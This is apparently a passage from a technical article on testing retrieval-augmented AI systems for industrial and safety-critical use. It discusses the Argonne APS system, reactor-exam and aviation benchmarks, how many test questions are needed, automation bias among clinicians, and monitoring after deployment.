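| The search finds only revision 3, and the answer is 45 N·m | Passes | A second search in the manufacturer's current records |
| The search misses the torque table, and the model gives 35 N·m from its weights | Flags a correct figure | A sufficiency check, followed by another search |
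| The table in the prompt has the footnote, but the answer omits it | Passes | A check that the answer includes every condition in the table |
| Chunking has separated the footnote from the table | Passes | A list of required conditions, or a search for exceptions |

A sufficiency check tests whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. It would detect the missing torque table but would accept the outdated revision 3 of the manual. A second search could find revision 4, but only if it avoids the problem that made the first search miss it. For example, rewording the query does not help if the plant's store contains only the old manual.

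A completeness check tests whether the answer leaves anything out. If the footnote is in the passage, software could extract each condition and warning and check whether the answer includes it. If the passage lacks the footnote too, the check needs an outside list, like the reference answers in Vals AI's test.

The facet-level tracing of Elchafei and colleagues could provide part of such a check. They divide a question into smaller ones and build a grid with a row for each small question and a column for each passage. An entailment model scores how well each passage supports the answer to each small question:

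$$\text{support} = P(\text{entailed}) - P(\text{contradicted})$$

If a row has no positive score, that part of the question lacks evidence. In the valve example, this would reveal the missing footnote only if one of the smaller questions was about oiled threads.

They use the grid to diagnose systems after the fact by comparing answers from the passages alone, from the passages plus the model's own knowledge, and from the model's knowledge alone. On medical questions, they classed 28.4% of the smaller questions as "evidence overridden", meaning the model ignored relevant passages, and 7.0% as retrieval failures. On HotpotQA, the figures were 42.3% and 5.8%. They conclude that models' poor use of evidence causes more hallucinations than poor retrieval does.

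Some failures that the study attributes to the model may be failures of the search. In one example, the passages did not fully establish that Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy, an American college football award. The model declined to answer from the passages alone and answered correctly when it could use its own knowledge. The study classified this as "evidence overridden" because the passages were similar to the question, although its explanation also called the evidence insufficient. A developer who relied on that label might try to change the model when the system needed a better passage.

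None of these detector studies measured how many more errors the additional checks would catch. Each check would also add false alarms. Three independent checks that each flag 10% of correct answers would together flag 27%, or about 257 of the 950 correct answers in the invented example. A lookup in the revision register should add far fewer false alarms, because it compares document numbers and dates instead of asking a model to judge the text.

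## Testing a whole system before operators rely on it

Published detector scores are weak evidence of how well a detector will work on a plant's own manuals, so the plant has to run its own test. It should test the system as a whole, because a fault in one part can cancel the benefit of another.

### Building the test

The best test questions are ones that staff have already asked. Search logs, work orders and shift notes preserve the vague wording, local abbreviations and missing hyphens that make retrieval hard. Someone who writes questions with the manual open tends to reuse its words, as happened with SQuAD.

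An engineer then writes a reference answer, or gold answer, from the document in force and splits it into separate facts. A fact is vital if leaving it out would make the answer wrong or unsafe, and any other fact is supporting detail. For valve V-2117, the torque limits of 35 N·m for dry threads and 28 N·m for oiled ones are vital, while the date of revision 4 is supporting detail. Vital-fact recall is the share of vital facts included in the system's answer. An answer of only "35 N·m" would score 50%, although it would pass a faithfulness check.

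The test also needs cases that put each premise of the argument for retrieval under strain.

| Case | Set-up | Right response | Dangerous response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Ask for the torque limit without mentioning oil | 35 N·m dry, 28 N·m oiled | 35 N·m |
| Superseded document | Put revision 3 back in the index beside revision 4 | The limits from revision 4 | 45 N·m |
| Missing replacement | Leave only revision 3 in the index | A notice that a later revision exists | 45 N·m |
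| No answer | Ask about a valve that the manuals don't cover | A statement that they don't cover it | A figure for a neighbouring valve |
| Conflict | Add a plant standard that sets 32 N·m | The governing figure, or both with their sources | One figure, with no mention of the other |

A single accuracy figure treats all failures alike. Suppose system A fails on 10 of 100 questions, each time by refusing to answer, and system B fails on 4, each time by giving too high a torque limit. B is more accurate, 96% to 90%, but only B's failures would lead an operator to damage a valve. Graders should rate each failure by what would happen if an operator acted on it, such as a delay, damaged equipment or an injury. The plant should limit the number of failures allowed at each level of severity, and set those limits before anyone sees the results.

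Once the full system has a score, engineers can switch off one component at a time and rerun the same questions. Researchers call this an ablation. The change in the score estimates what the component adds when the others are working. Two components that do the same job can each look useless in this test, because when one is switched off, the other still does the job.

### The system at Argonne

The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, keeps its operating knowledge in logbooks, controlled documents, maintenance requests, chat messages and other records. Sainju and colleagues built a system that searches eight such collections and can also look up live instrument readings. Over two months of use, it handled an average of eight queries a day.

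The system has three retrieval channels. Two are the familiar vector and keyword searches. The third is a knowledge graph, a network of 96,517 items such as faults, components and procedures, joined by relations such as "caused by" and "resolved by". A technician's description of a symptom can lead through the graph to the repair that fixed it last time. The system merges the three ranked lists with a weighted form of reciprocal rank fusion:

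$$\mathrm{RRF}(d) = \sum_{c} \frac{w_c}{60 + r_c(d)}$$

Here $r_c(d)$ is the document's rank in channel $c$, and the weight $w_c$ depends on the kind of question. For questions that ask for a specific value, the weights are 0.1 for vector search, 0.6 for keyword search and 0.3 for the graph. For troubleshooting questions, they are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The developers set these weights by hand based on operating experience.

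Even with the weights for a specific value, a search for V-2117 ranks the torque table for V-2118 above the correct one. The V-2117 table ranked first by keyword but 20th by vector, so it scores 0.6/61 + 0.1/80 = 0.0111. The V-2118 table scores 0.0113 because it ranked second by keyword and first by vector. If the graph also ranked the V-2117 table first, that would add 0.0049 to its score and reverse the order.

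After the model drafts an answer, a smaller model checks that the draft addresses the question, cites its sources and is concise. If the draft fails, the system rewrites it once. The optional corrective loop then scores the draft:

$$s = 0.4\rho + 0.3g + 0.3c - 0.05\,n$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is the relevance of the evidence, $g$ is how well the evidence supports the draft, $c$ is completeness, and $n$ is the number of names in the answer that the system can't verify in the graph. The system searches again, at most twice, if $s$ is below 0.4, if it rates less than half of the retrieved evidence as sound, or if at least three names remain unverified.

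The threshold is lenient. A draft with relevant evidence ($\rho = 0.8$) and a complete-looking answer ($c = 0.8$) scores 0.56 even if the evidence supports none of the answer ($g = 0$). The formula also has no term for a document's age, so an answer of 45 N·m from revision 3 could score a perfect 1.0.

In a separate daily step, the facility uses software to compare each record with its source and replace or delete those that no longer match. This removes an outdated manual if the new revision keeps the old identifier or if someone deletes the old file. If the revision has a new identifier and nobody deletes the old file, both versions would remain in the index.

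### The 50-question benchmark

To test the system, Sainju and colleagues built APS-Bench, a set of 50 questions about six of the collections. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from sampled records, with five real staff questions as examples. For each gold answer, the software pooled evidence from all three retrieval channels and split the answer into 3 to 10 facts, each labelled vital or supporting. GPT-5.4 also wrote the system's answers, so Claude models graded them, and a Gemini model graded the full system's answers a second time. The two graders agreed on individual facts with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

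This procedure favours the system. The developers kept a question only if a separate search could find its source record, which removes cases where the search fails completely. The questions are also worded like the records, and Sainju and colleagues accept that the scores are an upper bound on performance with staff's own questions. At eight queries a day, staff would have supplied about 480 of their own questions in two months. The main text describes one question that the system should decline to answer, and the question set has no category for superseded documents. Facility experts had not yet checked the questions or the labels.

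The first question, which asks what charge to request for a particular measurement set-up, shows why that check matters. The answer is 16 nanocoulombs. This number is labelled as two vital facts, the highest charge tested and the charge to request, but the condition that it applies only to that set-up is labelled as supporting detail. An answer that drops the condition would still get full marks for vital facts, just as "35 N·m" would if the footnote about oil counted as a detail.

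The table gives the results for five versions of the system. The last column is the share of claims in the answers that the retrieved evidence did not support.

| Version | Vital-fact recall | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search only | 63.8% | 11.2% |
| Keyword and vector search | 65.5% | 9.4% |
| The same, with the corrective loop | 66.1% | 7.9% |
| Keyword, vector and graph | 69.1% | 11.3% |
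| Full system, with the graph and the loop | 70.3% | 8.7% |

The full system scored 6.4 points higher than keyword search, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 points lower to 15.6 points higher. None of the ten pairwise differences in recall among the five versions is statistically significant. Even the best version left out nearly a third of the vital facts, which matters more to an operator than how the five versions rank.

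The loop raised recall only marginally, by 0.6 points without the graph and 1.2 points with it. It may do more to reduce unsupported claims, but the evidence for that is also weak. In a separate run, the researchers raised the threshold so that the loop ran on almost every question. One round changed nearly every answer, yet the share of supported claims rose only from about 89% to 91%. With four or five rounds, the share fell to between 81% and 84%. The loop also takes time. In a deployment test with ten demanding queries, the system took between 40 and 178 seconds to answer, a delay that is usually acceptable for a technician but not for a resuscitation team.

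For the removal tests, Sainju and colleagues used 19 questions, favoring harder ones. Removing the reranker had the only significant effect, lowering recall from 64.5% to 31.8%. But the system then fell back on an older method, in which a language model scored each passage, and this produced no usable ranking for 63% of the questions. The drop therefore measures the effect of replacing the reranker with a method that often failed.

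It is less clear how much a good reranker adds. On a smaller index, three working rerankers scored within 4 points of one another on mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if a relevant document always comes first. The best reached 86.9% when reranking keyword search results. For keyword search without reranking, the supplement gives 82.1% in one place and 62.1% in another, so the gain could be about 5 points or about 25.

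Removing the loop lowered recall on the 19 questions by 6.6 points, with an interval from a loss of 21.4 points to a gain of 6.2. Removing the small model's check on the draft raised recall by only 0.4 points but increased the share of unsupported claims from 7.7% to 11.4%, so an engineer who measured only recall would have seen the check as an unnecessary expense.

### Why recall alone picks the wrong model

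Recall measures the share of vital facts that an answer includes, so false statements don't lower it. Suppose the system tells a technician that the limit is "35 N·m dry and 28 N·m oiled, or 45 N·m for older gaskets", and the exception for older gaskets is invented. The answer is dangerous, but its recall is 100% because it includes every vital fact.

Sainju and colleagues kept the retrieval fixed and tested ten models for generating the final answer. Recall ranged from 58.1% to 70.3% and the share of unsupported claims from 5.6% to 30.6%, but a model's recall did not predict its share of unsupported claims. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall and a fairly low rate of unsupported claims, 8.7%, so a facility that can use any commercial model would do well enough by choosing the one with the highest recall.

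If a facility must run an open model on its own computers, choosing the one with the highest recall, rather than the one with the fewest unsupported claims, would gain about five percentage points more of the vital facts but at least quadruple the rate of unsupported claims. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest recall of the open models, at 67.7%. Gemma 4 31B reached 62.3%, but only 5.6% of its claims were unsupported, the lowest rate of all ten models. The larger open models had rates between 23.8% and 30.6%. In an answer with 12 claims, a rate of 5.6% means an average of 0.7 unsupported claims, and a rate of 30.6% means 3.7.

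Each result comes from a single run on 50 questions, so the exact ranking of the models is uncertain. A fivefold difference in unsupported claims is much harder to explain by chance than a five-point difference in recall.

### Nuclear tests

A regulator's exam is appealing as a test because the questions and the pass mark already exist. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, used the general engineering paper that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set for future reactor operators until 2021. They tested Gemma 4 31B on 14 past papers, with 697 multiple-choice questions in total. A candidate needs 80% to pass a paper, with no rounding up.

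The model could retrieve text from seven volumes of government engineering handbooks, which the researchers split either into fixed-length pieces or at section headings. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on 3,577 other exam questions with worked explanations. Each cell shows overall accuracy and the number of papers passed.

| Model | No retrieval | Fixed-length passages | Passages cut at headings |
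|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.9%, 0 of 14 | 62.3%, 0 of 14 | 64.6%, 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6%, 4 of 14 | 79.8%, 8 of 14 | 77.6%, 5 of 14 |

Retrieval alone was not enough to pass any exam paper, and fine-tuning contributed more than retrieval. Part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from familiarity with the exam. The researchers removed training questions that matched a test question word for word, but the NRC made about five questions on each paper by modifying old ones, and the originals could remain in the training data.

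Splitting the handbooks at headings worked better before fine-tuning, but splitting them into fixed lengths worked better afterward. A plant that had chosen how to split its handbooks for one model and then switched to another would have had the wrong setting, and would have found out only by testing again.

The exam leaves out most of what an operator would ask such a system, including questions about a site's own rules, technical specifications and emergency procedures. Human candidates must also pass a site-specific written exam and an operating test. Every question has a right answer among four options, and a blank scores zero, so a model that lacks evidence does best by guessing. A candidate can also pass with ten wrong answers out of 50, and misjudging an emergency counts no more than an arithmetic error. A score of 80% is evidence that a model has learned reactor physics, but it is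 little evidence of whether the model will find the current procedure or decline to answer when there isn't one.

*From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (De Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in daily use at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian company that runs nuclear plants. The regulatory questions it handles are about electricity rates, not reactor safety. The company must justify these rates to the Ontario Energy Board in thousands of pages of filings. The agent searches short passages first and opens a full document only when it estimates that the extra evidence will be worth the time and cost. In the logs, it made 67 passage searches and read seven full documents.

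The paper calls all six energy-board runs in its sample "successful" but does not define the term. The 14 runs in the wider sample took between 25 and 223 seconds. The paper does not compare the agent with the company's earlier, simpler systems on the same questions, so the logs show how the agent works but not whether its answers are better.

### Aviation tests

*Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for searching the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. The system treats each page as an image, so it can retrieve diagrams and tables as well as text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 400 test questions from the manual, and four people with maintenance expertise reviewed them. The system ranked the right page first for 69% of the questions and in the top five for 93.4%. Questions about diagrams were the hardest. The right page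 was in the top five for 84% of them, compared with 100% of questions about specifications.

The test of the answers was much weaker. For 100 of the questions, the researchers compared GPT-4.1's answer with the reference answer using BERTScore, which measures how similar the words are in meaning. The average score was 87.2%. An answer that gave the correct torque range, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, scored 86.6%, and the same sentence with a wrong number would probably score nearly as high.

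One failure involved removing a radio antenna. The search missed the page with the procedure and returned one with a parts diagram. GPT-4.1 wrote a sensible list of steps from the diagram but left out the manual's first step, turning the master switch off. The omission would barely lower a similarity score, but it would be a serious failure in a test that checks for vital facts and grades errors by severity.

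Ai, Karr and colleagues (2025) built 133 questions for *KEO* from aviation maintenance data. A knowledge graph helped most with the 83 questions about patterns across many records, such as recurring faults. The other 50 are about what action to take for a given fault, and ordinary passage retrieval remained effective for these procedural questions. But the researchers kept the records with the matching actions out of the searchable documents, to test whether a model could apply knowledge to new cases. In a hangar, a system should decline a question if its documents don't contain the answer, so a benchmark that rewards answering such questions would favour the wrong system.

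*A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes an assistant for people who apply European rules on drone operations. The rules were split by hand into one passage per article, so that each requirement stays with its conditions. The assistant answers only from retrieved passages, cites them, and responds cautiously when they are insufficient.

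The design suggests two further test cases. The document store omits figures, so the system should abstain when a question depends on a figure. ChatGPT also rewrites each table as prose before indexing. If it changed a number, any answer based on the stored text could repeat the mistake, so testers need to compare answers with the original table, not the stored text.

### How many questions are enough

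A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of safety. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ questions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

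A system that passes all 50 questions in a test could still have a failure rate as high as 5.8%, or about one question in 17, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a plant needs 2,995 questions without a failure, or about 4,700 in total if the system fails one.

| Questions, with no failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
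| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row uses the size of the energy-board sample at Ontario Power Generation. The limits also apply to each group of questions separately. APS-Bench has five troubleshooting questions, and a system that failed none of them could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%. In fact, all five versions of the Argonne system made unsupported claims on two of the five questions.

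Repetition does not satisfy the requirement. If a team writes 30 questions about each of 100 pages, one badly scanned page may spoil all 30 answers about it, so the 3,000 questions carry much less information than the formula assumes. Rerunning a question is a useful test of whether the model's answers vary, but it does not add a new question. The Argonne test scored the same stored answers three times, so Sainju and colleagues warn that the near-zero variation in scores does not measure variation between runs.

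The grader also has to catch failures reliably. If it misses one in five, the plant needs about 3,740 clean results instead of 2,995. At six minutes per answer, experts need 300 hours to grade 3,000 answers.

Few plants will do this for every kind of question. They can concentrate on questions where a failure would be severe and the possible questions are limited in number, such as those about torque limits. If the current manuals contain 400 such limits, a team could test all 400 and would not need to estimate an error rate for the limits themselves, though staff could still phrase questions in ways the team did not try. For rarer and more varied questions, the plant can require the operator to open the source, but the calculation must then include the operator's own error rate.

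### What operators catch

The Argonne, Cessna and reactor-exam tests end once the system has answered, so they don't measure whether a person would notice a wrong answer. The best controlled evidence on this comes from medicine, mostly from studies of systems that predict a diagnosis instead of citing documents.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

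| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. They would have misread some of those images without any suggestion, so the table somewhat overstates the harm.

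Showing the system's reasons may not help much. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When they also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

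The result is a reason to doubt that any added display will protect operators, but it doesn't show whether citations do. A heat map shows which parts of the input influenced the model's answer, whereas a cited manual page lets operators check the answer and may contradict it.

General warnings also seem to have limits. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six cases to 44 doctors whose training had covered how to evaluate AI output critically, with advice from ChatGPT available. Those who received sound advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The trial was small and did not test warnings placed beside particular answers, which differ from training in advance.

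These results suggest that the invented example from the start of the argument was optimistic. In that example, operators missed 20% of wrong answers, which gave a harmful-reliance rate of 0.4%. If they missed 55%, about the same share as the very experienced radiologists, the rate would be 1.1%. If they missed 80%, it would be 1.6%. A technician with the right page on the screen may do far better than a radiologist with an ambiguous image, but a plant should measure this before relying on it.

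A plant can run a small experiment to measure how well technicians catch the system's errors. The technicians work through simulated tasks in which some answers contain deliberate errors. One group sees only the answer, a second also gets a link to the source, and a third sees the source table with its revision number beside the answer and a warning if a later revision exists. The plant counts the errors each group catches and the correct answers each group wrongly rejects. It should report outdated limits separately from misquoted ones, because a link helps much less with outdated limits.

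### Monitoring and retesting

A system can pass its test and then deteriorate without anyone changing it on purpose. At Argonne, a change in the model service's response format silently disrupted the planner. In another incident, the component that expands acronyms stopped running in production because of a software mismatch. The system kept producing answers in both cases. On the 19-question subset, removing the acronym component lowered recall by 6.4 points, a drop too small for users to notice from day to day.

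A plant can catch such faults by running a few dozen fixed questions every night. Each question should depend on a particular component. For example, one might contain an abbreviation that only the acronym step can resolve. The software should check both that the component ran and that the answer is right. The plant also needs to log each live question, the documents and revisions retrieved, the model version and the answer. Without the revision numbers, nobody could later find the technicians who received the limit from revision 3.

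Evidence accumulates slowly in live use. At eight queries a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce about one failure every four months, and collecting 3,000 graded answers would take just over a year. Waiting for accident reports is therefore a poor way to monitor a small system. Each week, experts can grade a random sample of answers and every answer that an operator rejected. The random sample is essential because operators report only the errors they notice.

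When a document changes, some of the test's gold answers may become wrong. If revision 5 lowers the dry limit to 33 N·m, a test written for the earlier revision would mark the new limit wrong and the outdated one correct. APS-Bench stores the identifier of the source document with each gold answer, so software could flag every question that depends on a replaced document. An engineer would then update the answer and use the old limit to write a new superseded-document case.

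The team should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, prompt, encoder or way of splitting documents into passages, as the reversal in the reactor exam suggests. It should run the old and new versions on the same questions and read every answer that changed, since equal totals can hide new failures. If the new version gets ten more questions right but now omits the master switch, the team should reject it under the severity limits, regardless of its average. The team should also keep some questions hidden from developers, because after several rounds of adjustment a system may perform better on the questions they have seen than in actual work.

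Commercial providers can change or withdraw a model on their own schedule, which may force the plant to retest the system at a bad time. The plant decides when to change a model that runs on its own hardware, such as the one Hwang and colleagues ran on a single workstation.
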